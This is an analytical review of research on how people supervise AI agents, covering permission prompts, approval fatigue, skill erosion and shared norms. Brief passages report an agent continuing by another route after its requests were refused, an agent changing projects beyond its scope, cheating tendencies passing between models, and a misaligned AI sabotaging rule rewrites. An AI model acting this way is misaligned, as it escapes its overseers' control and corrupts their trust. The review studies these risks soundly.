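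*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used a fuller model of this trade-off to decide when an agent should stop for confirmation. In an experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred these checkpoints to checking only at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 working systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. But the trade-off models count only lost time, and some mistakes can't be undone.

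### Four ways to check an agent

The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed what it had done. Many agents also use permission prompts, which ask the user to approve one action before it runs. Each way of checking has its own blind spot:

| Way of checking | What the person judges | What can slip through |
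|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One request, before it runs | A harmful request among many routine ones |
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent proposes | A good plan that the agent carries out badly |
| Watching and interrupting | The work as it happens | Anything that happens while the person looks away |
| Reviewing the result | The finished work | Damage already done, or damage the result doesn't show |

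People combine several ways of supervising agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. They found that 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents, 52% checked the result at the end, and 31% reviewed changes step by step. But 40% also said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

People who supervise an agent carefully in one way may not do so in another. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running risky commands or reading sensitive files. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference could be due to chance. Unlike reviewing existing code, approving an action means predicting its effects, often in the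 middle of other work.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, the developers reported these habits themselves, and approving a familiar command without close review can be sensible.

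People don't necessarily judge plans well, even though plans are easier to read. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an early LLM agent through six simulated everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking trips. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed. The researchers scored from 0 to 1 how well people's trust matched each plan's quality. Group averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 for the sound plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 for the flawed ones, so people mostly trusted both. When people could edit the plans, they improved the worst one slightly and made the sound ones worse on average.

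On one of the six tasks, the plan was right but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out, so approving the plan didn't prevent the error. About 22% of people who could step in while the agent worked ended up with the right result, compared with about 5% of people who couldn't.

People also miss faults when they review an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied tests didn't reveal, and participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

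Better programmers caught more of these faults, but people with more experience of agents did not. People fixed 28% of the faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions did. This fits the earlier evidence that feedback helps, but because everyone got feedback, practice with the tasks could also explain the rise.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

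Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the main evidence on how supervision changes over months. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

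Interruptions rose too. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have learned where problems tend to occur and so target their supervision better.

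The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. Users who review each action can stop one by refusing it, but those who approve actions automatically can only interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people objected less often overall. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more steering, as Anthropic acknowledges. The rates of automatic approval and interruption are averaged separately across all users with similar experience, so the people who interrupt most may not be the ones who approve everything automatically.

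People also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person had already got enough help. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey. 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, while only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky command.

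Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 turns contain a serious error, and two users each interrupt 90 turns, a rate of 9%. Ana stops 40 of the 50 bad turns. Ben interrupts whenever he gets impatient, which is unrelated to errors, so he stops only four or five bad turns.

To tell Ana from Ben, researchers would need to know which turns contained serious errors, what share of those errors each user stopped, and whether the user stopped them before they did any harm. They would also need to follow the same people over time and compare tasks of similar difficulty. If people who move to automatic approval are targeting their supervision better, they should stop at least as large a share of serious errors as before. If they are becoming complacent, that share should fall, even as they interrupt more often.

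Some survey evidence suggests complacency. If people matched their supervision to the risk, the freedom they give an agent should depend a good deal on the kind of work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the kind of work explained 2% of the variation in freedom, while differences between developers explained 28%. This isn't decisive, because the other 70% includes any tailoring that individual developers do. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

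An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less supervision. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but part of the decline in checking may reflect well-calibrated trust.

### Approving by habit

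Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives more direct evidence about approvals. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them.

The 97% approval rate for prompts doesn't by itself show that people approve without reading. If only 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. The 39% figure for plans is also hard to interpret, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of a new requirement. They probably look at plans more closely than at prompts, but the figure doesn't show that they find the dangerous plans.

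Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

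For comparison, ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts. A rejection rate of 13.6% suggests that some testers noticed the danger, but 5% is barely higher than the rate for ordinary users. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people doing different work.

The testers were probably less careful because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 31% said they took more care at work than on personal projects. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of repetition. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous prompt, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

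Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why an automated check would replace most prompts by default. Still, the testers refused dangerous commands so rarely that the rate would worry us even if it were a large underestimate. If people at work refused four times as often, they would still approve almost half of the dangerous commands.

Many people no longer see permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. This suggests that if the number of prompts isn't reduced, people will often turn them off rather than read each one carefully.

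### Why attention fades

Approval fatigue occurs when people review an agent's permission requests less carefully as they receive more of them. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". In their survey, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful over time. Long before AI agents, computer security researchers had likewise found that people paid less attention to a warning each time they saw it.

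Automation complacency is a related problem, in which people monitor a machine less closely because it has been reliable. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that this gets worse when people are busy with other tasks, as many are when they use agents. They also cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves people to monitor a system they no longer operate. The less often the system fails, the less practice they get at catching its failures. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, the cruise ship that ran aground, had the same problem.

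Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that alertness can fade quickly. Some of the agent's faults made the tests fail, so people couldn't miss them. When the task right after such a failure had a hidden fault, people caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one faultless task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. With so few cases, the size of the drop is very uncertain, and overall people caught no more hidden faults after a visible failure than before one.

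Inattention can be rational. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read a prompt properly, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the harm takes an hour to repair. Reading then saves an average of 3.6 seconds per prompt, less than the ten seconds it takes. If the harm would destroy a 40-hour week of work, reading saves 144 seconds per prompt and is clearly worthwhile. People who have met only small mistakes will tend to learn not to read prompts properly, and a prompt that could destroy a week's work may look much like all the others.

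### Fewer, larger decisions

One response is to stop asking people about routine actions and save their attention for a few important decisions. Many users want this. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred to check in at key milestones and two others preferred to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

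Such a system could focus on actions that nobody can undo. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API, the service other companies use to build on Claude, appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions would ask for approval about four times. People might read four requests properly, especially if each one showed what the action would change. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines of code that have changed, were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review.

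But asking less often means that some dangerous actions never reach a person. The share that people stop is:

share stopped = share that reaches a person × share the person refuses

With a prompt for every action, everything reaches the person, and Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. If a more selective system passed on 80% of the dangerous actions, people would have to refuse 17% of those just to do equally well. That is about the rate the testers managed early in a session. Fewer prompts therefore make people safer only if the system selects the right actions or people look much harder at the ones they see. (An automated check that blocks actions itself adds protection of its own, but then it isn't the person who provides it.)

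It is hard to choose which actions a person should review. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access, but an agent that reads a password can then leak it. Systems also differ in how much human help they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, presumably because the second was better at flagging its doubtful cases.

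People may also fail to check an agent's actions more closely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people approved or refused each action. Another group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

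The people with rules saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that saw every action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. They felt no less in control than the other group. Perhaps having set rules made people feel that the risky part was over, but the experiment can't establish that, partly because the rules determined which actions people saw.

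Yan's results are a reason not to assume that fewer prompts are safer, but they aren't conclusive. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and some approvals were reasonable. For example, everyone in the rules group who was asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The rules also made decisions less frequent without making them larger or easier to judge.

Larger decisions also carry the risk that agents will do unwanted things within the limits people have approved. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued a different way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A person who approves a goal or a plan therefore still needs a readable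 record of what the agent did and a way to undo it, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited agents' actions.

The case for dropping routine approvals looks strong where actions are easy to reverse, since people give those approvals little attention anyway. The case is weaker for serious decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and someone who no longer handles routine approvals may have little recent practice at judging what an agent is about to do.

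## How AI use affects the abilities needed to check AI

People who hand work to an AI get less practice doing it themselves, and they may need that practice to notice when the AI goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where automation left operators to watch a machine and take over when it failed. After months of watching, a skilled operator may handle the controls like a beginner. But operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, when they need extra skill.

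Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a plant behaves only by running it and seeing the effects of their decisions. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run plants by hand, and she worried that their successors would never get the chance to learn this way.

Something similar could be happening with AI without anyone noticing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI adoption mostly show how people use skills they already have, and reveal little about whether newcomers are gaining those skills. A company's senior engineers might check AI-written code well today and have nobody to replace them in ten years. According to the paper, current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

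AI use could make people worse at checking AI in three ways. They may never learn a skill, because the AI did the work they would have learned it from. They may lose a skill they once had. Or they may still have the skill but put in less effort, as the testers who approved dangerous commands late in a session probably did. A low score on a test taken without AI could have any of these causes, so the score alone doesn't show whether someone needs teaching or may only need a reason to try.

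### Skills people never acquire

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to checking AI. It studied developers learning an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Anthropic, which ran the experiment, 52 mostly junior engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with the library, a Python one called Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

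The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who wrote the code by hand averaged 67%. The engineers with the assistant finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions, which test whether people can find and diagnose errors in code, a skill anyone checking an AI's code needs. Anthropic suggests that the engineers without AI learned this skill by running into more errors and fixing them on their own.

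Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Twelve engineers who relied on it heavily to write or debug code averaged less than 40%. Four of them kept asking it to fix or verify their code, and they scored lowest (24%) and took the longest. Seven others who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, though. People also chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The engineers took the quiz right after the task, so it didn't measure what they would know after months on the job.

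A puzzle experiment suggests why it might matter how people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put six objects in order using five clues. During a 20-minute practice period, some could have the AI reveal where one object belonged, in exchange for a fraction of a point. The researchers made this deduction large for some people and small for others, and tested everyone without AI before and after the practice.

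People who had practised without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. Even the largest of these differences could be due to chance. All three groups were about equally accurate at the end, but people who had had cheap help took longer over each puzzle (112 seconds, against 92 for those who had practised without AI). People who had worked longer on their own before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, how often people asked made no clear difference.

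People also need fact-checking skills to check a chatbot. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 640 US adults to three groups. One group judged news claims with an AI that led them through the evidence, another saw an AI's verdict with its sources, and the third read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited 321 more people, who checked claims by searching for themselves.

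| Group | Correct straight afterwards | Correct on new claims ten days later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI led them through the evidence | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| AI gave a verdict and sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% |

People did much better while the AI was helping them, but they didn't measurably improve at judging new claims. They also didn't end up worse than people who had had no help. The people who searched for themselves did much better, by 16 points, but some of that advantage probably reflects who was in the group rather than the effect of practice. Churina and colleagues didn't assign them at random alongside the others, and only 46% of them came back after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. Sixteen points is also a surprisingly large gain from one short session.

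The evidence that spans years is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that the paper links to AI was associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. The paper attributes this difference to selection, because contests that ban AI select people who use it to supplement their practice and screen out those who use it as a replacement.

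### Effort people withhold

Some people who do badly without AI could do better if they tried. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people, measuring both whether they succeeded and whether they gave up. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

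| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had used AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (could be chance) |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and almost anyone could solve three with an AI supplying answers. They removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before introducing the AI and used that score for exclusions, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six.

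Skipping accounts for only part of the gap. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, and the others solved 83%. If the AI group had skipped only 11% of problems and solved 71% of the rest, they would have scored 63% instead of 57%, which would close about six points of the 17-point gap. By the same calculation, less skipping would close about two of the six points in the second experiment and six of the 13 in the third. This split is rough because people probably skipped the problems they found hardest, and some of those who answered may have barely tried. Missed practice probably explains part of the rest, since people without AI had just worked through the earlier problems themselves.

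In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. However, people chose whether to ask for hints, and Liu and colleagues say this pattern isn't necessarily causal. The 37 people who reported not using the AI at all solved 89%, 12 percentage points more than the people who had no access to it, though neither group had help from it. The non-users were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the people who asked for hints may have been too. All these groups did about equally well on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems.

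The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, pay didn't depend on the answers, and the AI became unavailable without warning. Some people may have skipped problems out of annoyance. Liu and colleagues suggest a more worrying explanation: quick answers change how long people expect a task to take, so unaided work feels harder and people give more of it to AI. They tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the effect would last even a few hours.

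*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new ones alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new headlines was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session, almost entirely because participants missed more fakes.

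Both of the scores in this comparison came just after people had used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the drop as a decline from before the study started. On the items people judged at the start of each session, before using any AI, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues conclude that people partly recovered between sessions, and suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the drop. That sounds more like people trying less hard than losing skill. The study also had no group doing the same task without AI, so people may just have become bored with it by week four.

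Over the month, 18 of the participants (27%) became more confident that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes. Rani and colleagues say these people felt they were improving while they got worse, but the reported decline is for the whole sample, so some of the 18 may have improved. Someone who keeps reaching the right answer with help can easily mistake the AI's ability for their own. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people also did worse alone than their earlier results with AI suggested.

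### Skills people lose

To find out whether AI erodes a skill, researchers need people who already have it. Colonoscopy is a good case because clinics record how often doctors find an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths.

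*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 done without it afterwards. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News. The review found no other direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' skills. The season, or a change in the patients who had colonoscopies without AI, could explain some of the fall, according to the review.

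Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less well-tested measure than confirmed adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
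|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were between 0.76 and 1.12 times what they had been before (a 95% range). In Poland the odds fell to 0.69 times their earlier level, which is below that range, so the Norwegian results make a lasting drop of that size unlikely, at least among these doctors.

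The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. They also cite research in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on. The Polish doctors may have got used to searching less thoroughly, rather than forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. This seems likelier, because a skill built up over 2,000 procedures probably doesn't fade in three months, especially when doctors are still using it.

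The less experienced Norwegian doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last periods, but their unaided detection didn't clearly improve. Without a similar group that never used AI, it's impossible to tell whether AI held back their learning.

### When checking needs the skill itself

A lost skill matters only if people still need it. Someone who has forgotten long division loses very little as long as calculators work. Better AI can also make up for worse checking. Suppose an AI gets 10 of every 100 tasks wrong and a person catches half of the errors, so five get through. If the AI improves until it gets five wrong, five still get through even if the person no longer catches any.

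Liu and colleagues reply that some skills are steps towards others. People who never master fractions will struggle with algebra, even if they never need to add fractions by hand. The example with five errors also assumes that the remaining errors do no more harm than the earlier ones and that nobody ever has to take over from the AI.

How well people can check an AI's work depends a lot on whether they can test it without the skill needed to produce it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone with a calculator can multiply the proposed factors and see whether they give the original number. Someone who can't program can still test whether a button on a web page works by clicking it.

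When an AI misses a growth during a colonoscopy, nothing on the screen shows the mistake. The doctor can catch it only by searching the image, which is the skill the AI was supposed to support. The same is true of any job where the most likely error is an omission, such as reviewing a contract for a missing clause.

Tests can also have gaps that only a skilled person would notice, as with the hidden faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment. Bainbridge pointed out that someone monitoring a machine must know what correct behaviour looks like.

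Checking rarely requires every part of a skill, though. Anthropic expects that as AI writes more code, remembering the exact form of a command will matter less, but overseeing AI will require people to read code, debug it and understand the concepts behind it. By that standard, some forgetting is harmless. But the biggest gap in Anthropic's experiment was in debugging, one of the skills needed for oversight.

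AI also lets people take on work they never had the skill to do. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9% described using AI for work they previously couldn't do. Some learned new skills in the process, so AI doesn't always hinder learning. But the paper argues that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers who may be new to the subject have to judge it.

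Even a person who has kept every skill may be unable to check a system that is much better than they are. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If a plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable, but not which decisions are right. In an early argument for legible systems, she said that when people have to check the details, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

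### Staying in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems might require the most operator training, because they rarely fail. People who use AI could similarly do some of their work without it, or attempt a problem before asking for help. The puzzle and programming experiments fit this advice, but neither assigned people to use AI in a particular way.

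There is some experimental evidence that the design of the AI matters. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and others in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

Occasional unaided work may not be enough. The Polish doctors were still doing hundreds of colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate fell anyway. If they were searching less carefully, being shown what they were missing may have helped them more than extra practice.

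People may also dislike practising without help. Participants in the fact-checking experiment by Churina and colleagues rated almost every session at least 4.4 out of 5. The exception, rated 3.5, was the follow-up in which people who had done their own searches judged five unfamiliar claims without any tools. Workers who take pride in a skill may feel differently. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual control when no managers were there to stop them.

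## How individual habits become shared norms and vocabulary

People who use AI at work respond to what those around them expect, as the night shift did at Bainbridge's plant. Checking AI output may sometimes be a convention in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, a pattern that people follow because they expect others to follow it.

Suppose that reading AI-written code in full takes each engineer on a team an hour a day. The engineers also like to fit in, so they value reading at two hours of their time if all their colleagues do it, one hour if half do and nothing if nobody does. Each engineer then gains from reading whenever more than half of the others read. A team that starts with 60% reading will drift towards everyone reading, and a team with the same preferences that starts with 40% will drift towards nobody reading. Once nobody reads, an engineer who starts again spends the hour without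 the benefit of fitting in. The model leaves out the errors that reading would catch, and a serious error might revive the habit, but only if somebody noticed it.

Companies can also change many people's habits at once through a default setting, as Anthropic did when it made automatic approval standard in Claude Code.

### Why AI behaviour may be hard to change

Forethought's essay *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes four kinds of inertia that could make later models behave like today's. Much of the essay is about model specs, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave.

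Behaviour can pass directly from one model to the next, because companies train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. Companies mostly choose this text because it solves problems correctly, but it can pass on other tendencies too. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, then kept only its reasoning from attempts in which it hadn't cheated. A second model trained on that reasoning still picked up the tendency to cheat. Forethought expects that companies can remove a narrow, easily noticed behaviour with new training data, but that broad attitudes may be harder to change.

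Institutions are also slow to change their norms. A company's lawyers, researchers and leaders have to agree on a model spec, and engineers may then build training methods around it. The company has also seen the current version at work in billions of conversations, while any replacement could fail in unfamiliar ways. This reluctance to change might matter most if AI began to improve very quickly, because staff under pressure would probably keep the existing rules even for a far more capable system. They could ask an AI to help rewrite the rules, but the quality of a rewrite is hard to measure, and a misaligned AI could sabotage it.

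Users and developers also get used to how a model behaves. OpenAI found it hard to drop its GPT-4o model because users were attached to its manner. Developers may write software that relies on a model to refuse harmful requests, and would have to add their own filter if the next model didn't.

The last kind of inertia comes from public norms, such as the expectation that chatbots will be politically impartial. Forethought thinks these norms will mostly protect behaviour that people consider good. But if model specs became well known, even a neutral change to one could make people suspicious, much as sports fans study a new tournament rule to see whether it hurts their team. This inertia could grow if only a few companies built the leading models, and weaken if many companies offered models that behaved differently.

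When people start using AI in a new way, they aren't yet accustomed to how it behaves there. Forethought calls the period before defaults settle a "wet cement" moment. For example, agents rarely deal with people other than their own users, and they do so inconsistently. A Claude model running a vending machine might give a generous discount to anyone who asks nicely, or might bargain very hard. The first widely used defaults could be bad and could last a long time. Forethought therefore wants companies to prepare alternative specs, training data and tests before they need them.

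The essay makes a reasonable case that inertia exists, but it doesn't measure its strength. The experiments it cites concern direct transmission between models, and its case for the other three kinds of inertia rests mostly on comparisons with companies, software standards and public life.

### Whether habits with chatbots affect how people treat each other

Researchers have long found that people apply social habits, such as politeness, to computers. In a review article that presents no new data, Gu and colleagues propose that habits formed with computers can also carry over to how people treat each other, which they call norm leakage. For example, someone who gets used to giving a chatbot blunt orders might become blunter with coworkers.

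Their best evidence is the experiments with "Alex". Everyone worked with the same model, so differences between a human and a machine partner can't explain why those who knew it was an AI became harsher judges. The effect appeared whether they gave their judgements publicly or privately. It was small. A randomly chosen person from the AI group would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. People in the AI group also showed less positive emotion while they worked, so a passing mood could explain the result just as well as a habit.

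Gu and colleagues also describe economic games with 4,171 participants, in which people cooperated less with other people after interacting with uncooperative bots. In other research, people treated unfairly by an AI became less willing to punish unrelated human wrongdoers. These findings suggest that interacting with machines can affect how people treat each other, but the machines in these studies were uncooperative or unfair, whereas Gu and colleagues are mainly worried about chatbots that are too obliging.

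Research on obliging chatbots has mostly not measured whether habits spread. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments in which 1,604 people considered a conflict with another person and received either flattering or more balanced replies from an AI. Those who received flattering replies became less willing to repair the conflict. However, the AI had told them they were in the right about that same conflict, so this is evidence of persuasion rather than of a habit spreading.

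Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may also practise patience with a chatbot, and that text messaging was making people brief long before chatbots did. To find out whether norms are changing, researchers would have to follow people for months and ask those around them whether their own expectations had changed too.

### Shorthand between a person and a model

People who work together also develop a shared language. In a standard experiment, one person describes an ambiguous figure and a partner picks it out from a set. The first description might be "the one like a person skating with a leg stuck out", but after a few rounds the pair just say "skater". Psychologists call this temporary agreement a conceptual pact.

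*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 models and mixed pairs. Each pair went through ten figures five times, taking turns to describe them, and learned after every attempt whether the right figure had been chosen.

| Pair | Right choices at the start | Right choices by the end | Words per description at the start | Words per description by the end |
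|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two AIs | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and an AI | 54% | 70% | Between 20 and 58 | 30 |

People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, while GPT-5 relied much more on geometry. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short comparisons. Its messages became about as brief as a person's, but mixed pairs still made many more mistakes than pairs of people. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways before they can build a shorthand for them.

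In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had partners match 12 pictures of baskets over four rounds while talking freely. Accuracy improved only when both partners were people. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order or added new details to descriptions that had already worked, and some people gave up asking it to clarify.

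The researchers had turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that it would reply quickly, which may have made it look worse. Pairs of AIs scored 77% in the last round without reasoning and 92% to 100% with it, but the researchers ran each reasoning setting only once or twice. Both papers used models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Models can learn to use shorthand with people. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues trained a small model to prefer the shortest description that a simulated listener understood. When the model played a game in which it described photographs to people, its messages became 41% shorter over the course of the game and the listeners' success rose by 16%. A version trained only to be understood was more accurate but used much longer messages, so the shorthand mainly saved effort in this case.

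These games test whether a listener understands a description, not whether shorthand helps people predict a model's behaviour or detect its errors. Shorthand could also hide a misunderstanding if each side used the same phrase differently. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), AI agents used similar words whether or not they had played together before, apparently because of their shared training. A model may therefore repeat a user's phrase without having learned what the user means by it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites research in which language models did less than people to establish shared understanding and tended to respond as if they already had it.

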